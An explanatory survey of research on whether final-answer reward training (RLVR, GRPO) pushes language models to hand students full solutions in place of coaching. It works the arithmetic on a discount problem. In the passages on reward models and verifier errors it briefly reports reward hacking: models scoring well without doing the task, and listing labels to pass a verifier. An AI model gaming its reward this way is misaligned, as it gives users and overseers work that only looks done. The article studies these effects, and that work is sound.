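# Final-answer rewards in reasoning training and the habit of giving full solutions instead of coaching

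## Rewarding a final answer and coaching a student

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and code, and it lies behind most reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. People also use these models as tutors. A student usually needs help solving a problem, and a complete solution can take that work away from them. This raises the question of whether rewarding only correct answers strengthens a habit of solving any problem in the prompt, and whether that habit makes a model worse at helping students who should do the solving themselves.

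A small problem shows the conflict. A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount; what did it cost before? A student says $48, probably after taking 20% of $40, which is $8, and adding it back. But the shop took 20% off the original price, so $40 is 80% of the original, and the original was 40 ÷ 0.8 = $50. A model could reply with this working and the answer, or it could ask "20% of which price?" and wait. The question points to the student's mistake, but it contains no answer for a program to mark as correct.

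### The reward and the program that gives it

A final-answer reward depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. A program called a verifier checks this for each rollout, which is one complete response sampled from the model during training. On the shirt problem, the verifier would compare the model's final answer with 50. A lucky guess of 50 would earn full reward. Sound working with a slip in the last line would earn nothing, and so would a response that only asked "20% of which price?".

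The name RLVR dates from November 2024, when Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. The established technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, developers convert human preferences into a reward model and then optimize the language model to produce the responses people prefer. Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective and replaced the reward model with a checking function v. For a prompt x and a response y:

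v(x, y) = α if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

They set α to 10 after pilot experiments. Training maximizes the average value of

v(x, y) − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's responses have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the cost of moving. The formula therefore rewards correctness and charges for drift. It has no term for what the user learns from the response. The charge for drift could, on the other hand, help to preserve a good tutoring manner that the model had picked up earlier, since it makes every change more expensive.

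RLVR covers more than final-answer rewards. Half of the 29,946 training prompts in Tülu 3 were maths problems, which the verifier marked by comparing an extracted answer with the reference. The other half were instructions with a checkable constraint, such as a required number of paragraphs. A verifier can therefore reward a model for following a user's request if the request is simple enough to check. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, call data unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check the answer. Whole numbers and short expressions are easy to check, and unit tests can check code, but a long proof may need an expert. By this standard, a coaching question such as "20% of which price?" is also unverifiable, because there is no reference reply to match and the question's value depends on what the student writes next.

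### From Tülu 3 to a standard stage of training

Models had been rewarded for checked answers before November 2024. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that did this for maths alone, and OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 that September. In a review of 2025, the software developer Simon Willison dates the turn to reasoning models from o1 (Willison, 2025). *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) describes RLVR only as the assumed force behind o1, so how much the model owed to RLVR is less certain than this timeline suggests.

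The gains in Tülu 3 were modest. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems like the one about the shirt. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a far larger gain in *DeepSeek-R1*. For an experimental model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a raw language model, without first training it on worked examples. The model produced 16 rollouts for each question, and the reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

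Both teams had practical reasons to keep the reward simple. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, during large-scale training, the model found ways to score well without doing the task well. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's and got noisier results than with the verifier alone. A developer who wanted to reward good teaching would face the same difficulty, because the score would normally have to come from a learned model.

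In training R1-Zero, DeepSeek put a short description before every problem of a conversation in which the user asks a question "and the Assistant solves it". Every rollout was therefore a reply to a request for a solution. R1-Zero's AIME scores don't show whether it learned to solve problems when the prompt asks for a solution, which would not harm its tutoring, or to solve them whatever the prompt asks for.

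The same text instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, so that the user can be shown only the answer. With this hidden reasoning, a tutor can work out that the shirt cost $50 without telling the student. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, use this arrangement to train tutors. They remove the reasoning before the simulated student, a second language model, sees the reply. A tutor can then solve the problem without being at fault, and what matters is how much of the solution reaches the student.

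By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a passage that Willison reproduced. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant method for training large reasoning models after their initial training on text. Researchers still disagree about its effect on a model. *SynPlanResearch-R1* notes that it may teach new skills or only sharpen existing ones. This matters for tutoring because a model that already tended to answer every problem would not need to learn the habit from the verifier, and training might only make the habit more consistent.

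### What coaching asks for

Coaching means helping a student reach the solution through questions, hints and feedback, so that the student does the reasoning. In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven named the problem of deciding how much help to give the assistance dilemma. Macina and colleagues apply it to language models: a student given too little help struggles, but one given too much learns nothing because the tutor did the work. The problem predates AI tutors, and LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, which quotes Koedinger and Aleven, places it at the centre of a long debate between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery. Koedinger and Aleven argue that neither side will turn out to be simply right, because the best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows.

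A tutor can give many levels of help with the shirt problem. The tutor could ask the student to take 20% off $48, which gives $38.40 and shows the student that something is wrong but not what. Asking "20% of which price?" points to the mistake but leaves the student to fix it. A tutor who says that the discount came off the original price, and asks what fraction of that price the $40 represents, has supplied the central idea. Asking "$40 is 80% of the original, so what is 40 ÷ 0.8?" leaves the student only a division, and the only further help would be to give the answer, $50.

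Answer leakage occurs when the tutor gives the student the answer, or the decisive step, before the student has produced it. Macina and colleagues count a reply as leakage if it provides the solution outright or leaves only trivial work. By that definition, the question about 40 ÷ 0.8 probably counts as leakage, even though it never mentions $50. A cruder check that searched the reply for "50" would miss it. Leakage rates from two studies can therefore differ because the studies defined leakage differently.

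*TutorMoments* (2026) tests language models as maths tutors and judges their help by what the student needs at the time. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the group behind Tülu 3. Experienced teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions with American pupils in grades 2 to 7 and marked the points where a tutor had to choose between making a problem more accessible and pushing the pupil to think harder. A model over-helps only when it reduces the challenge more than that moment called for. The question about 40 ÷ 0.8 might be acceptable for a student who had been stuck for ten minutes but excessive for one who had just made a first attempt.

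Withholding help is not always right. A model that answered every message with "What do you think?" would never leak an answer, but it would be a useless tutor. A student who has never learned that a percentage has to be a percentage *of* something may have no use for "20% of which price?", and more questions of the same kind will only add to the frustration. That student may need to be told the method, perhaps on another example: a bag costs $30 after a 25% discount, so $30 is 75% of the original price, which was $40. The student can then try the shirt problem. In the teachers' annotations for TutorMoments, 738 moments called for support and 260 called for a push. The annotators were looking for places where a session could have gone better, so the ratio is not a rule for tutoring in general, but it is evidence against treating silence as good teaching.

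### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose a model responds to the student's answer of $48 with a full solution. Attributing this to final-answer training involves three claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

**The training strengthens the tendency to solve.** Testing this claim requires comparing the same model before and after final-answer training on prompts where a full solution is not the right response. For example, if a problem is missing a number, the model should point out the gap. Higher scores on maths tests do not establish the claim, because they show only that a model solves more problems when asked to.

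**The tendency carries over to tutoring requests.** Unlike a training problem, a tutoring request usually contains a student's attempt and often an instruction to guide rather than tell, and a model may well respond to those signals. Testing the claim would mean saving copies of a model before and after final-answer training, giving both the student's $48 with the same instructions, and comparing the replies. No study found so far has done this. Lambert and colleagues released versions of their Tülu 3 models from before and after the RLVR stage, but their own tests cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding, instruction following, chat and safety, not tutoring. The available tutoring studies mostly compare different models, which also differ in size, data and later training.

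**The habit is hard to remove by instruction or further training.** Experimenters can test this on a finished model by telling it to coach, or retraining it with a reward for teaching, and measuring how much its behaviour changes. Instruction has some effect. Ai2 tested seven models with a plain request to tutor well and again with a prompt that specified when to help and when to hold back. Every model scored higher with the fuller prompt, though even the best still had plenty of room for improvement.

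A habit's persistence doesn't show how it began. Macina and colleagues attribute this one to pretraining text, which is full of questions followed by answers, and to human-feedback training that scores single replies for immediate helpfulness and so doesn't reward a question whose benefit appears several turns later. Both could produce a tutor that announces $50 at once, even if the model was never trained with a verifier.

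## How the training update treats a solution, a wrong answer and a hint

Final-answer training could strengthen the habit of giving full solutions even if pretraining or human feedback started it. Whether it does depends partly on how a training update affects the probability of a reply that stops at a hint, which simple arithmetic can show.

RLVR maximizes the expected reward. For a prompt x, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, write this as

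J(θ) = average of R(x, y) over responses y drawn from π_θ(· | x).

Here θ is the model's weights, R(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and π_θ(· | x) gives the probability of each possible response. Training cannot change the reward for a given response, so it can raise J only by shifting probability from low-reward responses to higher-reward ones. Nobody can list every possible response to a prompt, so the trainer samples a few and uses those.

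### Eight attempts at the shirt problem

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and scores each against the rest. The score of rollout i, its advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is the rollout's reward. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

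Suppose the model attempts the shirt problem eight times. It reaches $50 five times, gives $48 once, and twice asks "20% of which price?" and stops. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the mean is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Each correct solution gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77. The wrong answer and the two hints each get (0 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ −1.29.

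The student's mistake and the question that might help the student find it receive the same score because there are only two levels of reward. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier that gives a positive reward for a correct answer and a negative one "for other situations", which would include a hint. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change in the size of the rewards. A reward of 10 for success, or of −1 for failure, would produce the same +0.77 and −1.29.

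As Chen, Su and colleagues point out, GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. The words "20% of which price?" get an advantage of −1.29 if the reply ends there, but would have got +0.77 if one of the five correct solutions had opened with that question and then answered it. So the update discourages stopping after the question, but it doesn't discourage asking it. If this carried over to tutoring, a tutor might ask a good question and then answer it in the next sentence.

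A hint would probably still fail the answer check even if the model had solved the problem in its hidden reasoning. The R1-Zero template asked for the answer in the part of the response meant for the user, so a rollout that worked out $50 privately and then showed only a question would have no answer there for the verifier to accept.

The advantages change with the make-up of the group:

| Eight rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Each solution | Each wrong answer | Each hint |
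|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 solutions, 1 wrong answer, 2 hints | 0.625 | 0.484 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 7 solutions, 1 hint | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | none sampled | −2.65 |
| 6 solutions, 2 wrong answers | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 | none sampled |
| 8 solutions | 1 | 0 | no update | none sampled | none sampled |
| 8 hints | 0 | 0 | none sampled | none sampled | no update |

A lone hint among seven solutions gets −2.65, about twice the penalty in the first group. The easier the model finds a problem, the more heavily GRPO penalizes each reply that fails to solve it. Easy problems are also the ones a tutor could most readily solve for the student, but a model that nearly always solves them will produce few hints to penalize.

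### Groups with no hints, and groups with no failures

In the group with six solutions and two wrong answers, the update doesn't directly penalize hints, because the model never produced one. Most groups probably contain no hints, since a template like R1-Zero's does little to prompt the model to end its response with a question.

Hints can still lose probability indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out how one update shifts these probabilities. Rewarding a correct rollout raises the scores of the tokens it used and lowers the scores of the alternatives, each in proportion to its current probability. Penalizing a wrong rollout does the reverse. An unsampled hint is one of the alternatives in both cases. The advantages in a GRPO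 group add up to zero, so at the first token, where all eight rollouts start from the same prompt, the two effects on an unsampled hint should roughly cancel. The model learns from such a group to prefer correct solutions to wrong ones, but it learns very little about hints.

Over a whole training run, the balance may be less even, because GRPO reduces the variety of a model's responses. Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained a maths model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. GRPO raised its accuracy on a single attempt from 63.2% to 76.3%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell slightly, from 96.9% to 95.5%, and when they trained only on correct rollouts, that share fell to 91.2%. Some rare but successful approaches had apparently become rarer. The same might happen to rare hints, but the researchers counted correct answers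 and did not look for hints.

The effect on a model's tutoring may depend on whether training penalizes hints or never samples them. If training often penalizes hints, the model repeatedly learns not to end a reply with a question, and this could carry over to other settings. If hints never come up, training may barely change the model's ability to give them, and any harm to its tutoring would have to come from less varied replies or a stronger tendency to solve the problem.

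When all eight rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that such groups also make training less stable because they reduce the useful signal in a batch. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, therefore keeps only prompts for which some rollouts are correct and some are not. Once a model solves the shirt problem every time, more training on it does not strengthen the habit of solving. A group with seven solutions and a hint still produces an update, and the updates continue until the hint stops appearing. If the model answered with a question all eight times, every reward would be zero and there would again be no update.

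The same arithmetic applies to code. Suppose the task is to write a function that averages a list of scores, and the usual mistake is forgetting that the list may be empty. A tutor might ask, "What is the length of an empty list?", or write the function with one line left blank. In DeepSeek's training, a compiler ran the model's code on prepared test cases. The question contains no code to run, and the unfinished function would fail the tests, so both would earn zero, like a program with a bug. With five working programs, one faulty program, one question and one unfinished function, the advantages would again be +0.77 for each working program and −1.29 for each of the other three responses.

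A model can also pass the check without fully doing the task, and training does nothing to preserve the parts of the task that the check leaves out. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes problems in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often list the label of each example instead of inferring the rule, because the verifier accepts that too.

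### From training problems to a student's message

The training prompts contain no student and no request for a hint, so any effect on coaching has to come through generalization. A model uses the same weights to solve maths problems and to answer students, so an update made for the first can change the second. The GRPO formula does not show how large this effect is or whether it helps or harms coaching. It could help, because a better problem solver might also be better at spotting where a student went wrong.

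Learning does not always carry over even from one maths problem to another. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models and found hard problems on which the models never improved, even though they sometimes answered correctly and were rewarded. For the smallest model, these made up 30.2% of the problems it had initially solved less than a tenth of the time. They then compared the problems' gradients, the direction in which each problem's correct solutions would shift the weights. The gradients of easy problems were similar to each other, but those of the unlearnable problems had little in common with any others, which would explain why training on other problems did not help. Nobody can tell in advance whether a tutoring prompt resembles the easy problems or the unlearnable ones. Comparing its gradient with those of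 ordinary maths problems would test this directly, but Chen, He and Zhao compared only maths problems.

Like the Tülu 3 objective, DeepSeek's version of GRPO penalizes drift from an earlier model, which could limit the spread. This protection is limited because training computes the penalty only on rollouts for training prompts. If the model became more inclined to give students the answer while its replies to maths problems stayed the same, the penalty would not increase.

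The penalty is often weak as well. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set β, the weight of the penalty, to 0.001, and every 400 steps it replaced the earlier model used for comparison with the latest version. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so for most of the run the penalty measured drift from a recent version of the model rather than from the original. Zhu, Xia and colleagues observe that reasoning training commonly gives the penalty a tiny weight or omits it, and DAPO is one method that omits it.

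Models trained by reinforcement learning seem to stay fairly close to their starting point without help. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. At similar performance on a new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less of what they could do before. The proposed reason is that a task usually has many successful solutions, and a model that learns from its own samples tends to settle on those nearest to what it already did. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that drift on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

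*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it reports a much weaker correlation between forgetting and drift. The correlation was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27) across its models, methods and datasets, and more drift did not always mean more forgetting. A small drift on maths problems is therefore only modest reassurance about everything else. Both studies also measure forgetting by performance on other tasks, and a model could keep its scores on all of them and still become quicker to tell a student the answer.

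### Which choices the training changes

Several recent experiments suggest that much of the gain from final-answer training comes from models learning when to use abilities they already have. If the training mostly taught them new mathematics, it would be hard to see why it should change how they respond to students.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they found a vector that prompts the base model to take such a step when added to its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. The base model then wrote solutions, and wherever the two models predicted different next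 tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the difference in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model, with steering on only about 5–12% of tokens. The effect was clearest in the largest pair, where the base model scored 69.5% on grade-school problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. For four models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, the average recovery was only 11%. When Venhoff and colleagues chose the kind of step at random, recovery in two of the pairs fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

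They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has. The evidence is weaker for larger models on harder problems, where the hybrid recovered only 49–60% of the difference. The "when" in their title refers only to choices the model makes after it has begun to solve the problem, such as whether to check a sum or try another method.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by GRPO, on 120 AIME problems. Training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. In the main experiment, the base model wrote the solution, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the trained model's choice was used. This affected only about 4% of tokens, yet it raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. Each substituted token also changed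 what the base model wrote afterwards, and the solutions grew to almost twice their usual length.

The first word alone had a surprisingly large effect. The trained model usually began "Alright, I have this problem...", and in 16 attempts at a problem it used 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with "Alright" and let it write the rest itself, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain. Starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, so the exact figure for a single word is somewhat uncertain. A simple rule that imitated the trained model's later habits by inserting "Wait" at set points cut accuracy to 4.5%. Most of the useful changes were to ordinary words.

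Of these results, a fixed opening is the closest to a habit of starting to solve. But every prompt in the experiment asked for a final answer in a box, so the results, like R1-Zero's scores, do not show how the model would have opened a reply to the student. It might begin "Alright, I have this problem..." whenever it sees a price and a percentage, whether or not a student has asked for a hint.

### When training weakens a setting in the prompt

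The hypothesis about tutoring requires a habit of starting in a certain way that is strong enough to override a signal in the prompt calling for something else. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found something similar in Qwen3 models, which have two modes. In thinking mode, the models write out long reasoning before they answer. In the other mode, the prompt contains an empty reasoning block, which signals that the reasoning is over and the model should answer directly. The researchers trained three of these models with GRPO on maths problems, always in the second mode, and rewarded only correct answers.

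All three models drifted back towards thinking mode. In the largest, with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, average response length from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the number of words such as "wait" and "hmm" from 1.3 to 13 per response. Before the training, the same model had scored 74% in thinking mode. To test whether the drift and the accuracy gain were connected, Zhu, Liu and colleagues identified a small part of the model's activations that separates the modes and reset it to its original values while the trained model wrote. This removed 75% of the accuracy gain, compared with 22% when they reset an equally large part chosen without regard to the modes.

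The reward did not score length or reasoning, but it may still have caused the drift. When the original model answered the same question several times, its correct responses resembled thinking mode slightly more often than its wrong ones. GRPO reinforces whatever distinguishes correct responses from wrong ones, and a small difference can add up over many updates. Zhu, Liu and colleagues checked this by computing one GRPO step from the original model's responses. The step moved the model's activations towards thinking mode by 0.0075, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the modes. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, the activations moved slightly in the other direction.

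This is the best support in the three papers for the mechanism behind the hypothesis. A final-answer reward can make a model less responsive to a setting in its prompt when ignoring the setting helps it reach correct answers. A request to coach is also a signal about how to respond, and ignoring it would help a model produce the answer.

The comparison fails in an important respect, however, because the empty block was in every training prompt, so the models could learn directly that acting against it increased their reward. Ordinary RLVR prompts contain no request to coach, so training doesn't directly teach a model to ignore one. Both Qwen3 modes also aim to solve the problem, and moving from short solutions to long ones is a smaller change than moving from asking a student a question to answering it.

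Together, the three papers make it plausible that final-answer training changes which existing behaviours a model uses, and that changing a few early words can redirect a whole reply. None of them tests tutoring, so it remains open whether this training changes how often a model coaches instead of giving a full solution. The one-step method could test this with little compute. A researcher would take a model that sometimes coaches, apply a single GRPO step computed on ordinary maths problems, and measure whether the model has become more likely to give a full solution to the student who answered $48.

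## What the training does when solving is the wrong response

If the shirt problem left out the size of the discount, nobody could solve it, because a shirt that costs $40 after the discount could have cost any amount above $40 before. A good response would point out the missing information or ask for it but, like a hint, would earn no reward from the verifier. Researchers have tested the same models on problems like this before and after final-answer training. These tests involve no student, but they are the closest available evidence on whether the training strengthens the tendency to solve.

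### Unanswerable problems before and after training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) ran the most direct comparison in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They took solvable problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems, and had OpenAI's o3-mini make them unanswerable. o3-mini could choose among five kinds of change, or leave a problem alone if no change would look plausible. For the shirt problem, the five changes might be deleting the 20%, replacing it with "at least 20%", making it 120%, asking about a hat the problem never mentions, or dropping the question.

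In one of their real examples, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting at 1, and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number, which is 7. The altered version omits "starting at 1", which makes many answers possible. A model with ordinary final-answer training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 problems and judged about 87% of o3-mini's rewritten versions to be properly unanswerable. For testing, the researchers used 246 altered problems that people had verified, 600 unanswerable word problems from an existing set called UMWP, and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, from another set called SelfAware.

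Song and colleagues trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. They instructed the model in every question to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On a solvable problem, a correct answer received a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal received 0. On an unanswerable problem, only a refusal received 1.

Training on solvable problems alone made all four models refuse less often on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. In some cases the refusal rate fell by more than 80% relative to its starting value. The starting rates were already low, between 0 and 20% when averaged over the test sets.

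In a second set of runs, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The table gives refusal rates after training with and without this change.

| Model | Word problems (UMWP) | Factual questions (SelfAware) | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
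| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The small maths model hardly responded to the 10% mix, but its average refusal rate reached about 90% when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. The 10% mix was enough for the other three models, which lost only 2 to 5 percentage points of accuracy on grade-school problems. A half-and-half mix reduced accuracy more, lowering Qwen2.5-7B's average on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%.

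The two instruction-tuned models often reached their new refusal rates within the first 50 training steps. This speed suggests that they could already recognise many unanswerable problems and needed only a reward for refusing them. That fits the evidence that final-answer training mostly changes which existing behaviours a model uses. The 99% score on factual questions is harder to interpret because all five answerable test sets were mathematical, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored just as well.

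The line about not knowing the answer also limits what we can conclude about tutoring from the experiment. The description suggests that this line appeared in the ordinary training runs too. If so, the models could refuse a solvable problem and get no reward, so training would have penalized refusals directly. Models probably give few hints during ordinary maths training, so it may weaken coaching much less than the training here weakened refusal.

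### The same test on Tülu 3

The published versions of Tülu 3 allow a test without that problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary fact, such as the weight of a dog whose owner asks how much medicine to give it. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains, as judged by a second language model. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

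Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. The first two stages, in which the model imitated good replies and then learned from preferences between replies, increased abstention on most kinds of question. The RLVR stage then reduced abstention. The 70-billion-parameter version showed a consistent pattern.

The prompts in that stage were maths problems and checkable instructions, which gave the model no apparent reason to practise abstaining or to learn not to abstain. The effect therefore seems to have spread from the training tasks to a different kind of request. It would have to spread in the same way to harm tutoring. But half the prompts were instructions, so the maths reward may not have caused all of the decline.

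By contrast, abstention on questions with missing facts, which most resemble the shirt problem without its discount, dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model was only imitating replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples it imitated contained few such questions. Training without a verifier can evidently teach a model to answer when it should ask.

The best-known figure from *AbstentionBench*, an average 24% drop in abstention among reasoning models, is also weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning. It comes from comparing two models, s1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Both learned by imitating long reasoning written by other models, and neither had its own reinforcement learning for reasoning. The figure shows that a model can pick up the tendency to abstain less by imitating a reasoning model's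 written work, but not where the reasoning model got that tendency.

*AbstentionBench* counts a request for the missing fact as abstention, along with "I don't know" and answers hedged with caveats. The decline in abstention after RLVR may therefore include fewer clarifying questions, but the overall score does not separate these from other kinds of abstention. The distinction matters for tutoring because a flat refusal ends a conversation that a question such as "How large was the discount?" would continue.

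### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Several studies suggest that reasoning models often detect that a problem is unanswerable but try to answer it anyway. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that these models often detect a missing premise early but hesitate to commit to that judgement. They reread the question and guess at what the user meant, producing responses two to four times as long as those to well-posed questions. Models without reasoning training give shorter replies and identify the gap quickly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain.

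Kirichenko and colleagues also found doubt more often in their models' hidden reasoning than in the final replies. Giving s1 more room to reason raised its accuracy on solvable problems, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models and caused little unnecessary abstention.

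These findings make unanswerable problems a somewhat closer comparison to tutoring. A tutor that tells the student the answer is $50 has usually understood both the problem and the request for help, but chooses the wrong kind of reply. If final-answer training affects that choice, better mathematical understanding would not protect the tutor from that effect.

### Instructions attached to a maths problem

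A model used for tutoring is usually given an instruction, so it matters whether reasoning training makes models worse at following instructions in general. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a test called MathIF from 420 maths problems. Each problem comes with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as answering in under 500 words, using no commas, or ending with "Any other questions?" The best of 23 reasoning models followed every instruction on only 50.7% of the problems.

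That comparison mixes models with different training histories, so Fu and colleagues also trained four models in several ways. One group was trained to imitate 18,000 long solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. A second group had the same training followed by GRPO with a final-answer reward, and a third had GRPO without the imitation step. The table converts the paper's percentages into the number of prompts, out of 420, on which each model followed every instruction.

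| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | Imitation, then GRPO | GRPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 33 | 32 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 33 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 34 | 36 | 33 |

Obedience fell in every row, but reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly and unevenly. After GRPO alone, the four models obeyed 37 fewer prompts in total, and Qwen2.5-7B accounted for 23 of those. Differences of two or four prompts could easily be due to chance. Imitation alone lowered the total by 56 prompts, and adding GRPO afterwards made almost no further difference. All four models also obeyed very few prompts to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall. A model that already follows most instructions, as a commercial tutor would, might react differently.

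Response length seems to explain part of the effect. Fu and colleagues continued training a small distilled model with the same kind of final-answer reward but varied the longest response allowed. Before this training, the model followed all instructions on 72 prompts and had a maths accuracy of 36%. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it followed all instructions on 80 prompts, but its accuracy fell to 29%. With a limit of about 8,000, its accuracy rose to 40%, but it followed all instructions on only 60 prompts. A final-answer reward can therefore accompany slightly better instruction following if responses stay short.

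Repeating the instructions at the end of the hidden reasoning also helped. When Fu and colleagues did this, Qwen3-32B followed all of its instructions on 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Some failures to follow instructions therefore seem to occur because the model loses track of a request made thousands of words earlier. An instruction to coach could get lost in the same way, and a reminder just before the reply might partly prevent that.

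However, no MathIF instruction requires a model to leave a problem unsolved. A model told to avoid commas can still give the answer, so a low score shows poor control over the form of a solution. A tutor has to follow an instruction that rules out giving the solution.

### Familiar problems in place of altered ones

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested such a conflict in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* by changing a condition in well-known problems so that the usual method gave the wrong answer. In the rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci sequence, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model interpreted the phrase as temporarily infertile and produced the familiar growing sequence. When told that another puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a model treated the statement as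 a typo.

The full test has 84 altered competition problems and 80 altered puzzles. To distinguish models that misread a changed condition from those that recognized it but didn't follow it, Jang and colleagues had a language model check the first 15 paragraphs of each piece of reasoning for signs that the solver had recognized the change. They calculated accuracy only on attempts that passed. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 74.3% with its thinking mode off and 38.3% with it on. DeepSeek-V3 scored 66.2%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.7%.

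The pattern did not hold for every model or test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 70% on the puzzles in either mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 14 points on the puzzles when it reasoned at length, but less than one on the altered AIME problems.

Most of these pairs are one model with its thinking mode on and off, so they measure the effect of long reasoning rather than training. V3 and R1 come closer to a before-and-after comparison of training, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. But R1's training included more than final-answer rewards, and Jang and colleagues say they did not determine which part of reinforcement learning, if any, causes the problem.

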